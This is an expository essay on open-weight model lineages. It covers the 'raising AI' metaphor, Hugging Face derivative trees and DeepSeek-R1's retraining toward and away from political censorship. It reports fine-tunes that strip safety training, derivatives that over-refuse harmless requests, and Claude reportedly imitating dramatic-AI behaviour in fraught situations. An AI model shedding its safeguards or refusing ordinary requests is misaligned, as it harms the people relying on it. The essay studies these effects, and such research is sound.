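# Open-weight models as lineages: who answers for the values of a model's descendants

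## Base models, their derivatives and the idea of raising an AI

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download. The weights are the learned numbers, billions of them in a typical language model, that determine how the model responds to text. Anyone with a copy can run the model or train it further, so a single release often becomes the ancestor of many other models, whose values can differ from the original's and from each other's. A model's values here are its stable tendencies to favour, endorse or refuse things across many situations. The word implies nothing about feelings or consciousness.

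*PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) describes two copies of Mistral-7B, a model from the French company Mistral AI, trained on different political material. One copy was trained on about 9,000 samples from Truth Social, a platform with a conservative audience, and the other on about 11,000 samples from left-leaning political forums on Reddit. When asked for a reasoned opinion on public education, the Reddit copy called it a fundamental right for all children, while the Truth Social copy called it "a joke" and a way to indoctrinate them. The researchers selected these answers for display, and the Reddit copy was not a consistent partisan (it described its own ideology as libertarian and trailed off in a stray fragment). The pair shows that copies of one model can give opposite answers after different training, but not how reliably they do so.

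Several parties helped shape each answer. Mistral AI's training gave both copies their English and whatever they had learned about schools. Strangers on two platforms wrote the posts. A third model, Meta's Llama3-70B, filtered those posts and paired them with instructions, and three academics chose the political goal. People who describe AI training as raising a child usually have one child and one household in mind, and it is hard to identify either here.

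### How one set of weights becomes many

Training starts with pretraining. A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Pretraining adjusts the weights, written $\theta$, to make this sum as small as possible over a vast body of text:

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The penalty is large wherever the model gave a low probability to the token $x_t$ that came next. For instance, training raises the probability of "Paris" after "The capital of France is". *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting model as an extremely powerful auto-complete tool. It also argues that a model learns most of its patterns of reasoning at this stage, along with whatever values the raw text carries.

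Post-training then gives the auto-complete tool a conversational manner, a set of refusals and some stated values. A pretrained model may well follow a question with five more, as if extending a quiz, but after post-training it answers the question.

Fine-tuning continues the training of existing weights on a smaller set of examples, as with the two Mistral copies. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) point out in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* that the party that fine-tunes a model need not be the one that first trained it. Fine-tuning can also take little computing power. In *PoliTune*, Agiza and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original table of weights $W$ unchanged and learns a small correction to add to it, $W' = W + sBA$, where $B$ is tall and thin, $A$ is short and wide, and $s$ is a fixed scale. A square table with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers.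 At rank 16, the setting they used, the two thin tables together hold about 131,000, or under one per cent of that. They trained the model on a single graphics processor.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models. The simplest method averages them number by number. Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers publish and download models, gives an example in its *Hub documentation* of a merged model with two parents, InfinityRP-v1-7B and mistral-7b-v0.1-layla-v4. The merged model has two training histories, even though averaging involves no further training.

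Quantization stores the same weights with fewer digits. Seven billion weights take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is small enough for an ordinary laptop. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* advises publishing such versions for users with limited computing power and recording how their performance differs from the original's. Quantization also involves no further training, but the rounding may slightly change the model's behaviour.

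Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, which transfers behaviour without copying weights. Aydin and colleagues imagine a teacher model handing on its knowledge, skills and values until the student is almost the teacher "reborn". *PoliTune* did something similar on a small scale. For a second batch of training data, it used Llama3-70B to write both a favoured and a rejected answer to each instruction, then trained Mistral-7B towards the favoured ones. The resulting model descends from Mistral-7B by weights, but a good part of what it learned to express came from Meta's Llama3-70B.

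### Bases, lineages and series

Lee and colleagues explain that a "base" model is so called because it is often just a starting point. Many developers use the word only for a model that has had no training beyond pretraining. Hugging Face uses it more loosely. According to its *Model Cards*, the publisher of a fine-tune, an adapter (a separately stored correction, such as a LoRA), a quantized version or a merge can name the model it came from as its base. One of the two parents in the merge above is a base in this sense, though its name suggests that it is itself a derivative of Mistral-7B.

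The label "base_model" has confused people who work with Hugging Face daily. In the discussion under julien-c's *Add base_model*, a proposed change to a model's page, one participant asked whether the label could become "original_model", since "base_model" also described the models combined in a merge. The answer was that Hugging Face had settled on one label for fine-tunes, merges and quantized copies, which yields a tree of dependencies that one can trace backwards. The result is not strictly a tree, because a merge rejoins two branches. A base model is therefore a base relative to the models derived from it, and a lineage, or model family, is a base together with everything that descends from its weights.

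A model series, by contrast, consists of the successive models that one maker releases under one name. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, belong to one series, but a newer model in a series need not contain any of an older one's weights. Hugging Face records this relation in a separate field, "new_version". On the page for layla-v3, the field links to layla-v4, which indicates that the newer model supersedes the older, but not whether layla-v4 was built from layla-v3. People who speak of a chatbot growing up from one version to the next may therefore be describing a series of different models that share a maker, a name and perhaps some training material.

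### The child machine and its successors

The comparison with upbringing is about as old as the field. Turing (1950) wanted a machine that could pass for a human in conversation, and estimated that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might write the program by hand. He observed that an adult mind comes from an initial state, an education and other experience, and suggested that it might be quicker to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. He supposed, hopefully, that a child's brain was something like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets.

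In Turing's account of the machine's education, a punishment signal makes the events just before it less likely to recur, and a reward signal makes them more likely. He added that these definitions do not require the machine to have feelings. He also expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the pupil, which is still true of people who train neural networks.

Turing proposed that an experimenter teach one child machine, see how well it learned, then try another. Later versions of the metaphor mostly dropped this succession of machines. Turing explicitly compared this process to evolution, with the structure of the child machine as hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. His proposal is therefore closer to a lineage than to the upbringing of a single child. But his experimenter decides which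 machines to keep and which to drop, and nobody has that control over a model's descendants once its weights are public.

Philosophers have written about raising AI as parents raise children. Rini (2017) wrote in *Raising good robots* that parenting is already a way to teach morals to alien intelligences, and asked whether the same methods could work on robots. Stinson's *Raising an AI Teenager* explores the theme through Ted Chiang's fiction. In an interview excerpted in Belshaw's *How to Raise Your Artificial Intelligence*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argued that humans have faced a version of the alignment problem for as long as they have had children. Parents want each new generation to have decent goals, even though it will live in conditions they cannot foresee. She thought caregiving might therefore be a powerful metaphor for relations with AI, although nobody is yet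 "in the ballpark" of raising AIs as if they were humans.

By 2025 and 2026 the metaphor had spread from essays into technical proposals, books and the way AI companies' own staff talk. Aydin and colleagues proposed "model raising", which would build values into a model from the first token of pretraining. Two books were titled *Raising AI*. The one by the computer scientist De Kai addresses the general public as AI's parents. The other, by the information scientist Chirag Shah (2026), recommends giving a system autonomy in stages, starting with strict rules while its abilities are narrow, moving to explanation and negotiation, and reaching partnership once it surpasses people in some domains. Shah denies that AI is a child, conscious or owed rights, and says he borrows the method of parenting but not the sentiment. Finn (2026), in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, worries about the many frightening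 stories about AI in the training data.

Amanda Askell is the philosopher who leads work on the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Mint's *This philosopher is teaching AI to have morals* reports that she compares her work to a parent's, and the article calls Claude "her only pupil". In an interview for W Magazine's *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, Askell said she thinks of Claude's traits in terms of its training, as she would trace a person's to childhood. She also admitted worrying that Claude will end up a "troublesome teenager".

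### The detached lever

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, gave the best-known objection to the idea of raising an AI in 2008. He called it the detached lever fallacy, after a television plot in which a captain takes the control lever from an alien ship and uses it to make his own ship dematerialize as the aliens' did. A real lever does nothing without the machinery behind it, and Yudkowsky argued that kind but firm parenting likewise does nothing for an AI that lacks the machinery it acts on in a child.

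He argues from biology. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always grows it, because it must also sense the cold and connect that sense to fur growth. An onlooker who sees the fur appear after the cold arrives credits the cold alone. On his account, children who return kindness for kindness are also running a conditional response, which natural selection built over a very long time. A program has that response only if somebody put it there, so a system that simply maximizes paperclips would still do so after the most affectionate upbringing. Anyone able to build a disposition to become kind under loving care could more easily have built in kindness directly.

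Yudkowsky still made this point after machine learning took over the field. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a written exchange with the blogger Scott Alexander, he argued that nobody can map present-day training onto the specific mechanisms that raising a human child relies on "and expect the same result".

The best reply to Yudkowsky is that pretraining on human text gives a language model many responses that no programmer wrote. His original target was a program that people write line by line, which does lack any response they leave out. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics with either right-leaning or left-leaning answers, in dry academic prose. The models shifted in the matching direction on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste, none of which the training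 examples covered. Something already in the weights made training on economics answers also affect what sort of person the models sounded like. Finn relates a similar report from Anthropic that, in ethically fraught situations its post-training had not covered, Claude fell back on expectations from pretraining about how an AI assistant in a dramatic story would behave.

Upbringing does affect a model, then, though not in the way a parent would expect. Graham and colleagues also asked their models 160 questions about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork or stir a pot. The right-trained models preferred right, clockwise and starboard, while the left-trained ones preferred left and counterclockwise. Parents who taught a child free-market economics would not expect it to change how the child stirs a pot. These findings refute the claim that upbringing can do nothing for a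 machine, but they don't refute Yudkowsky's warning against predicting the outcome from experience with children.

### Who the parents are

Even people who like the metaphor of raising an AI disagree about who the parents are. De Kai argues that they are the public, because AI systems copy people as children copy their parents. Ordinary users shape these systems through what they like, share and engage with, he says, and should organize somewhat like a school's parent-teacher association. A 2026 review, *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, accepts the metaphor but rejects the idea that users are the parents. The reviewer observes that children also copy siblings, classmates and neighbours, who don't become their parents as a result. A parent takes responsibility for a child, controls its early surroundings and helps form its values before it goes out into the world, and users have no comparable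 access to an AI system.

The reviewer assigns the roles differently, comparing research scientists to genetic or evolutionary forces because they determine what kinds of mind are possible. The engineers who run the training are early parents, and the companies that deploy a model are later parents, who decide its environment and context. Users are the community the child moves through. Regulators are something like child protective services, and like them tend to be underfunded and uneven in practice.

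This is the more persuasive scheme, mainly because it ties parenthood to control. But it assumes that control declines with distance from the laboratory, which is false for an open-weight model. Agiza and colleagues started as users of Mistral-7B, but once they had downloaded and trained it, they had more influence over its politics than its makers did. The reviewer grants that the roles blur in practice, and with open weights a member of the community can become a parent by copying the model and training the copy.

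### What the metaphor takes for granted

Four assumptions make the comparison with child-rearing feel natural, and they fare differently once weights are public.

One assumption behind the idea of raising an AI is that there is a single pupil. This no longer holds once a model's weights are published. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three open-weight models into 11 personas each, including a humorous one, a deeply caring one and a malevolent one, with little or no effect on general capabilities. With up to 33 characters built on three models, there is no sensible answer to how any of the three "turned out".

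The idea of raising an AI also assumes that the pupil has one continuous history. Shah's stages need this, since the trust a system earns at one stage is supposed to justify more freedom at the next. A single fine-tuned model has a history that can be traced back to its base, but the lineage as a whole has no single history, because anyone can return to the original file and begin again from there, which no parent can do with a child. Merged models fit the assumption even less well, because each has more than one past.

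The metaphor also assumes that someone could name the educators. With open-weight models, this is harder but sometimes still possible. The original developer is usually known, and Hugging Face lets publishers name a model's base and the datasets used to train it. Yet Lee and colleagues note that many models called open-source are released with their parameters and no information about the training data, so people who download them may have no record of what they were trained on. Records of later retraining often contain only what the uploader chose to enter.

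Parents assume that nobody can later rewrite their child's values. Shah makes this explicit when he recommends parenting as the proven method for beings "whose values we can't program directly". Open weights weaken the comparison with parenting most on this point, but closed models weaken it too. Graham and colleagues changed the leanings of GPT-4.1, a closed model, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. OpenAI can refuse a customer or shut down the service, whereas the publisher of open weights cannot recall the copies. Fine-tuning is much less direct than editing a list of principles, because it works through examples and often changes more than the trainer intended. But it does not need the model's cooperation, and parents have never had a comparable way to change a child's values.

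### Three questions that "upbringing" runs together

Asking whose upbringing produced a descendant's answer means asking at least three questions. What caused the descendant's values? Which people, if any, deserve credit or blame for them? Could the model itself deserve either?

The causal question is the most tractable, since researchers can hold the base fixed and vary the later training. The two Mistral copies had the same base, so their later training accounts for the difference between them, but the base may still have contributed to the values of both. To separate the contributions, Graham and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved a model's answers along a left–right scale, and compared this with how far the original model moved when its prompt contained five examples from the same training set. On economics, prompting recovered most of the shift, so the model could already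 produce such answers before fine-tuning. On other topics, fine-tuning moved the answers much further than prompting did, though part of that gap may reflect quantity, since fine-tuning used 200 examples. Changing the base was perhaps more informative. Outside economics, the right-leaning and left-leaning data moved GPT-4.1 by 0.19 and 0.17 in their respective directions, but moved the open-weight Gemma-3 by only 0.04 and 0.09. The training set-ups also differed, so the base may not explain all of the contrast. Still, the result suggests that the effect of fine-tuning data depends on the base model, and that no fixed share of a descendant's values can be attributed to the base.

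Credit and blame depend on more than causation. Mistral AI's work was necessary for both answers about public education, but the company chose neither. Its share of responsibility depends on what it could have foreseen, what it permitted and what it might have prevented, as well as on the choices of people downstream. Lee and colleagues divide the making of an AI system into stages, at each of which someone makes decisions with consequences under copyright law. They decline to say who should be liable, and moral responsibility is unlikely to be simpler to assign.

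Whether the model could deserve credit or blame is the most contested of the three questions. Turing's rewards and punishments don't help answer it, since by his definition they only change what a machine is likely to do next. When W Magazine asked Askell whether talking with Claude felt like talking to someone or something, she said that neither quite resonated. In Mint's *Why AI developers should not create systems trained to claim human attributes*, the chief executive of Microsoft AI objects that Anthropic trains Claude to act as if it were a moral subject, and that people may then take its fluent statements about its own values as evidence of a mind. If he is right, a model's apology is not evidence of guilt. Even if he is wrong, when a lineage has thousands of members, someone would still have to decide whether the guilty party is the base model, the derivative that gave the answer,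 or a character that several sets of weights can produce equally well.

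## What the family trees on Hugging Face show

By the summer of 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had 151,448 derivatives on Hugging Face, and developers had added roughly 180 to 210 a day throughout the first seven months of the year. Constellation Research quotes both figures from Hugging Face's mid-year report. Google's models had 82,506 derivatives, and Qwen's total was 2.6 times Meta's.

Other counts differ considerably. In March, Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 113,000 derivatives in the Qwen family, or over 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen. In August, according to Fortune (2026), Alibaba claimed more than 300,000. Hugging Face's two main figures are consistent, since the gap of about 38,000 equals six or seven months of growth at the stated rate, and the March figure may well date from around the turn of the year. Alibaba's figure is harder to reconcile with either, but Alibaba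 may define derivatives more loosely or include models hosted elsewhere.

Some of these derivatives are only format conversions, which matter little for values because nobody has retrained them. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the mid-year report, mentions 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models, often quantized ones, on personal computers. Qwen's makers published only 54 of those. If all the conversions are among the 151,448 derivatives, they make up 19 per cent of the total. The share of conversions could be higher, because other formats exist, or lower if the main count leaves some out.

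Most of the models on the site also have few users. According to The AI Wire's summary, 85.6 per cent of the site's 2.96 million models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5 per cent of the models account for 99.2 per cent of all downloads. Hugging Face's March report put the share below 200 at about half, so the two reports probably measured it differently. The number of derivatives is therefore a better measure of how often people build on Qwen than of how many of its descendants people use.

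### The model tree

Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, define a model tree as a set of models with an arrow from each parent to each child. The root is a pretrained model, and every other model has exactly one parent. Leaving out settings such as the learning rate, each arrow stands for

$$\theta_{\text{child}} = \mathrm{FT}(\theta_{\text{parent}}, D)$$

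where FT is fine-tuning that starts from the parent's weights and $D$ is the new training data. Two siblings share $\theta_{\text{parent}}$ and differ in $D$. A grandchild has been through the operation twice:

$$\theta_{\text{grandchild}} = \mathrm{FT}(\mathrm{FT}(\theta_{\text{base}}, D_1), D_2)$$

Whoever chooses $D_2$ starts from whatever $D_1$ left in the weights, and need not know what $D_1$ contained.

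LoRA fits the family tree because it produces one set of weights from one parent. But a merge has more than one parent, so it turns the tree into a network. The network still has no loops, since no model can descend from itself.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped these relations across the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. Merges were much rarer than other derivatives. The researchers suggest that if merging spreads, nearly all the models could end up in one connected network, making it hard to say which lineage a given model belonged to.

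One of their examples is the family of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. When they took their snapshot, the family had 147 members, made up of IBM's base model and 146 derivatives over five generations. The base had eighteen children, five fine-tunes and thirteen quantized copies. Only two of these, both fine-tunes, had children of their own, and one had far more descendants than the other. The remaining 128 derivatives all descend from the base through those two models. Whoever trained the two had a chance to affect nearly the whole family, which matters for responsibility whether it was IBM or a stranger.

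Most families are broad and shallow. Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 parent–child pairs linked by fine-tuning, but only 40,922 chains that reached a grandchild and 10,965 that reached a great-grandchild. A few lines reached nearly 40 generations. Models from one brand can also belong to different families. Laufer and colleagues put Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B in separate families because each size is a base in its own right. Since Alibaba has released more than 460 open models, the 151,448 Qwen derivatives belong to many trees.

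### Unrecorded parents

The maps show an arrow between two models only if someone recorded the link. Ogawa and colleagues point out that naming a base model on Hugging Face is optional and that the site has no way to check the answer. Even an uploader acting in good faith may leave the field empty, enter the wrong model, or republish someone else's work without its history.

Intermediaries make a model's lineage harder to trace. The third-largest source of derivatives in the mid-year report is Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized and ready-to-fine-tune copies of other people's models, many of them from Alibaba's Qwen family. A developer who starts from such a copy may name Unsloth as the parent, and the link back to Alibaba then depends on Unsloth's records. According to Hugging Face, independent developers, including intermediaries like Unsloth, accounted for 39 per cent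 of downloads in 2025, up from 17 per cent before 2022.

Laufer and colleagues could count only the relationships that people had logged, so the maps do not show how many parents are missing. A model without a recorded parent may be a base model trained from scratch or an undeclared derivative.

Ogawa and colleagues tried to recover parentage from the models themselves. Fine-tuning on a task makes a model assign higher probability to the correct answers in that task's training data, and they expected the model's own children to inherit most of the increase. For a candidate parent $f$ and a model $m$, they compute

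$$\delta_\tau(f \to m) = \text{average of } \big(S_m(x,y) - S_f(x,y)\big)$$

over examples from task $\tau$, where $S$ is the average log-probability per token that a model assigns to answer $y$ after question $x$. If $f$ really is the parent, the difference should be large and positive for the one task that separates them, and close to zero for the rest. If $f$ is the grandparent, two tasks should stand out. Swapping parent and child reverses the sign, which gives the direction of descent. The method then picks the tree with the highest total score.

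One method for identifying a model's parent chose correctly 74 per cent of the time on 25 small trees, built from three base models and seven tasks, when the researchers tested it with the original training examples. Guessing would succeed about 17 per cent of the time on a tree of seven models. But the method needs a complete list of the tasks, no missing generations and no merges, and real families on Hugging Face don't reliably meet any of these conditions. The experiment does show that a parent's training can leave a measurable trace in its descendants, even if nobody recorded it.

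### Why siblings resemble each other more than their parent

Laufer and colleagues borrowed methods from evolutionary biology, with a model's metadata standing in for its DNA. The metadata is a short structured record of things like the licence, languages, task and software library. They turned each record into a list of numbers, one per term, by multiplying how often the term appears in the record by the inverse of the share of all records that contain it. A term found in half of all records gets a weight of 2, while one found in a hundredth gets 100, so that sharing a rare trait counts for more. The similarity of two models is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

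$$\text{sim}(i,j) = \frac{v_i \cdot v_j}{\lVert v_i \rVert \, \lVert v_j \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means that the two records contain the same terms in the same proportions, and a score of 0 means that they share no terms. This comparison covers only families linked by fine-tuning.

Models in the same family were much more alike than models paired at random. Surprisingly, two siblings resembled each other more, on average, than either resembled its parent. Being in the same generation generally mattered more than being close on the tree, though in one of the four-model arrangements a parent and child were the more similar pair.

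Under random mutation, a model should instead resemble its parent more than its siblings, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose each trait changes with probability $\mu$ each time a model is fine-tuned, independently of changes in its siblings. A child then matches its parent on a fraction $1-\mu$ of traits, on average. Two siblings match on a trait if neither has changed, which has probability $(1-\mu)^2$, or if both have changed to the same new value, which has probability $q\mu^2$, where $q$ is the chance that two changes agree. When changes are random and there are many alternatives, $q$ is close to zero. At $\mu = 0.2$, a child would match its parent on 80 per cent of traits and its sibling on only about 64 per cent.

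For siblings to be the closer pair, the calculation requires

$$(1-\mu)^2 + q\mu^2 > 1-\mu, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \mu > \frac{1}{1+q}$$

Even if every change goes the same way ($q = 1$), more than half of the traits have to change, so directed change is not enough unless it is also frequent. Laufer and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their data, describing mutation as fast and directed.

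The direction probably comes from the people doing the fine-tuning. They tend to want similar things, such as an English chatbot, and many use the same software, which fills in the same fields. Siblings with different trainers can end up alike because the trainers share habits, even if the parent was only a convenient starting point. Resemblance in these records is therefore weak evidence of what the original developer passed on.

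There are also reasons to be careful about the size of the effect. Siblings share a metadata tag naming their parent, which the parent itself lacks. Unless the comparison left this tag out, it would push the scores in the observed direction. The tag is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the general pattern also held for model cards, the longer descriptions on each model's page. However, automatically written cards often name the parent too. Large families also dominate the averages. A parent with 500 children contributes 124,750 pairs of siblings, while a parent with five contributes ten, so the result may largely describe the offspring of a few very popular models.

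### Licences, languages and documentation

Licences show the drift most clearly. Of 320,065 recorded inheritances, about 48,000 (14.98 per cent) involved a change of licence. For each pair of common licences, Laufer and colleagues checked which way the change usually went, then looked for a single ranking that agreed with as many changes as possible. The ranking they found fits 84 per cent of the changes, whereas the best ranking would fit only about half if the changes had no direction.

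Commercial and restrictive licences mostly sit near the top of the ranking and permissive ones lower down, though there are exceptions, such as the Llama 3.3 licence, which comes after MIT. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone distributing a derivative to pass on its terms. Yet when the child of a Gemma-licensed model carried a different licence, it was most often Apache-2.0 or MIT, which have no such requirement. The researchers infer that the preference for openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. Carelessness could produce much the same pattern if uploaders choose the label they know best. Either way, the original developer's conditions can disappear from the record within a generation.

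The number of listed languages also tends to fall, from many for a base model to one or a handful for its fine-tunes, usually including English. These lists show what uploaders claim, so a model listed as English-only may still answer well in French.

Documentation gets thinner from parent to child, which is more of a problem for anyone trying to trace how a model was trained. Where both parent and child had a model card, the child's was about 5,000 characters shorter, or roughly half the length. About 30 per cent of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". The further a model is from its original developer, the less a reader is likely to learn from its page about who trained it, on what data and why.

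None of these traits is a value in the sense that matters here. The two copies of Mistral-7B that Agiza and colleagues trained on Truth Social and Reddit posts could have the same licence, language, task and library, and so look nearly identical by this measure, while giving opposite answers about public education. Learning how values change down a lineage requires questioning the models.

### Testing the descendants

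In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) were mainly interested in a method for repairing weakened safeguards, but they first measured how far a small number of public fine-tunes had moved from the post-trained versions released by the original makers. They started with about 2,700 derivatives of four small base models, narrowed these down by keyword and documentation quality, and picked a varied set by hand. The detailed results cover two lineages, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, with smaller panels for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen.

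The tests used 12,538 prompts from 15 public benchmarks, and the researchers held back about 40 per cent of the prompts for the main scores. The tests measured whether a model refused harmful requests, refused to help with cyberattacks, and accepted harmless requests that sounded risky, as well as how well it did on general knowledge and reasoning. Three other AI models judged the answers by majority vote. All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

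The eight Llama models lost an average of 4.9 points on safety and 4.8 on cyber misuse. But one of them, Llama-3.2-1B as it was before Meta's post-training, should be excluded. It is an ancestor of the post-trained version, so its low scores don't show that safeguards wore off. Without it, the average losses fall to 3.1 and 0.6 points. Most of the remaining safety loss comes from one fine-tune, Aegis-SFT-DPO, whose scores resemble the pretrained model's on three of the four measures. It may descend directly from the pretrained model, in which case it never had Meta's safety training. The other six models lost an average of 1.25 points on safety and gained 4.3 on cyber misuse.

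The Qwen models changed in a different way. The table gives each one's change from Qwen3-1.7B, as Han and Takahashi measured it.

| Derivative | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi-Coder | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| DynaGuard-1.7B | +0.5 | −4.3 | −23.0 | −13.6 |
| hh_harmful | −2.7 | +2.9 | −18.6 | −5.9 |
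| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 | −0.6 |

All four models became worse at accepting harmless requests, by 20 points on average, while their scores for refusing harmful ones rose in some cases and fell in others. Qwen3-1.7B-FC improved greatly on safety but lost the most on harmless requests, which looks more like general reluctance, or a failure to answer normally, than better judgement.

On harmless requests, these models are more like each other than like their base, as in Laufer and colleagues' metadata. Any two of them differ by 11 points on average, while they differ from their base by 20. On harmful requests, they differ from each other by 16 points on average and from their base by only 9, which is closer to what random change would produce. Four models are too few to establish a general rule, but these results suggest that models in a lineage may change in similar ways in one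 respect but not in another, so the values of Qwen's descendants may not have changed in any single direction.

A model's label did not predict its behaviour well either. Some public derivatives exist to remove safeguards, and the researchers deliberately included some of these. Yet one such Llama derivative lost only 1.9 points on safety, far less than Sushi-Coder, a coding model. This may be partly because every test began with an instruction to refuse unsafe requests, which could have hidden differences between models. The safety notes on a model's card were also a poor guide to its scores.

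The sample is too selective to support an estimate for derivatives in general. Han and Takahashi favoured models with good documentation, whereas the typical derivative has a short and often automatically generated model card. They also chose for variety, so unusual models make up a larger share of the sample than of the site. Their results show that descendants of one base can differ widely in what they refuse, but not how common any particular change is among the hundred thousand or more that nobody has tested this way.

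## DeepSeek-R1, retrained in opposite directions

DeepSeek-R1's lineage is better documented than most. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025. By the end of April, two American companies had retrained them to answer political questions that R1 avoided. In September, Huawei and Zhejiang University released a version retrained to avoid such questions more reliably. Each group that retrained R1 started from the same 671 billion weights and publicly stated its aim.

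### What came from the weights and what came from the app

R1 is a reasoning model, so it normally writes out its working before it answers, and users of DeepSeek's app could watch it do so. When Fortune (2025) asked the app about the suppression of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang, it typed out paragraphs on human rights violations, then replaced them with a stock message. A model cannot delete text that is already on the screen, so a separate filter in DeepSeek's service must have done this. DeepSeek's API, which programmers use to access the model, had a filter too. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test with 646 sensitive topics, nearly all in Chinese, in which the API sometimes returned the error "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer.

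A downloaded copy of R1 has no such filter, but it still gave censored answers on these subjects. *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line*, by the advocacy group Human Rights in China, relays a user's finding that a local copy repeated official propaganda. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) studied this behaviour systematically and found that R1 usually skipped its reasoning on such questions and went straight to a reply that sounded prepared. Asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 left its reasoning blank and declared that Taiwan had always belonged to China, using the "we" of an official statement. Replies of this sort made up 97.3 per cent of the censored answers, and flat refusals made up the other 2.7 per cent.

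To build their test, Naseh and colleagues drew 96 categories from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet. They collected questions from Reddit and Twitter and added some written by GPT-4o. They discarded any that one of three other models flagged as harmful, to separate political censorship from the refusals that most developers train into their models, such as refusing to explain how to build a weapon. They then kept only the 10,030 questions that R1 censored.

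R1's score on that set is 100 per cent by construction, so it doesn't measure how often R1 censored sensitive questions in general. A separate set of 2,880 questions, 30 for each category, is a better measure. R1 censored every question in 66 of the 96 categories, and more than 90 per cent of the questions in 86 of them. It censored a smaller share, two thirds, of the questions about the Great Leap Forward.

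Censorship also varied by language. When the researchers translated the 10,030 prompts, R1 censored 99.6 per cent in Chinese, 81 per cent in Korean and 61 per cent in Farsi. The kind of task mattered even more. Direct questions on these subjects triggered censorship, but the researchers saw no sign of it when they asked R1 to summarize and translate the deleted articles themselves, along with 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects.

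### Two retrainings towards answering

Perplexity, an American AI search company, announced R1-1776 on 18 February 2025, in a post that TestingCatalog reproduced. On the model's Hugging Face page, *R1 1776*, the company says it aimed to remove "Chinese Communist Party censorship" and provide "unbiased, accurate, and factual information".

According to the company's account in Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*, human experts first identified about 300 topics that the party censors. Perplexity used these to build a classifier, a program that recognizes questions on those topics in several languages. It ran the classifier on questions from users who had agreed to let the company train on them, and collected 40,000 prompts. Each prompt needed a good answer that included reasoning, and Perplexity reported that finding these answers was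 among the hardest parts of the work. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* notes that the company did not disclose where it got the answers. That is a serious gap in the history of R1-1776, because those answers helped form whatever views the model now expresses on China.

In an example from eWeek, both models were asked how Taiwan's independence might affect the share price of the chip company Nvidia. R1 restated China's claim to the island and offered no financial prediction. R1-1776 gave a financial analysis that listed export bans, tariffs and cyberattacks as ways China might retaliate. Perplexity tested R1-1776 on more than 1,000 examples, using human annotators and AI judges, and reported that it was fully uncensored and reasoned as well as R1.

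Microsoft released MAI-DS-R1 in April 2025 to "reduce CCP-aligned restrictions and enhance harm protection", according to its model card (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party). The company was trying to make the model refuse less on one set of subjects and more on another.

Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, who announced the model for Microsoft, describe about 350,000 training examples on blocked topics in various languages. They drafted the answers and reasoning with Microsoft's internal models and R1 itself, so R1 supplied both the starting weights and some of the data used to change them. Another 110,000 examples came from a public dataset for teaching models which requests to decline.

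Microsoft's main test had 3,300 prompts in 11 languages. MAI-DS-R1 answered 99.3 per cent and R1-1776 answered 99.1 per cent, a negligible difference. Hassan and colleagues report that MAI-DS-R1 answered 2.2 times as many as R1, which implies that R1 answered about 45 per cent of these supposedly blocked questions. The variation between languages that Naseh and colleagues found may partly explain that figure. An AI judge rated how well each answer addressed the question, and MAI-DS-R1 scored 1.3 times as high as R1-1776. Hassan and colleagues suggest that R1-1776 lost marks for answers that were factual but followed a template.

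The two American models differed more on harmful requests. On 320 such requests from HarmBench, a public test, MAI-DS-R1 produced harmful output less than half as often as either R1 or R1-1776. In one of Microsoft's published examples, R1 and R1-1776 both wrote a romance-scam script under an educational disclaimer, while MAI-DS-R1 declined and pointed to ways of recognizing scams. MAI-DS-R1 also refused to give the full lyrics of Billy Joel's "Piano Man", which the other two printed. Perplexity's retraining had made R1 more open about Chinese politics but left its handling of scams and copyright much as it was.

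### A retraining towards silence

Chinese regulators require AI models to reflect "socialist values" before companies release them to the public, according to Reuters. Huawei and Zhejiang University developed DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which appeared in September 2025, to meet such requirements more fully than R1 did. DeepSeek apparently had no part in the project, though its founder had studied at Zhejiang University.

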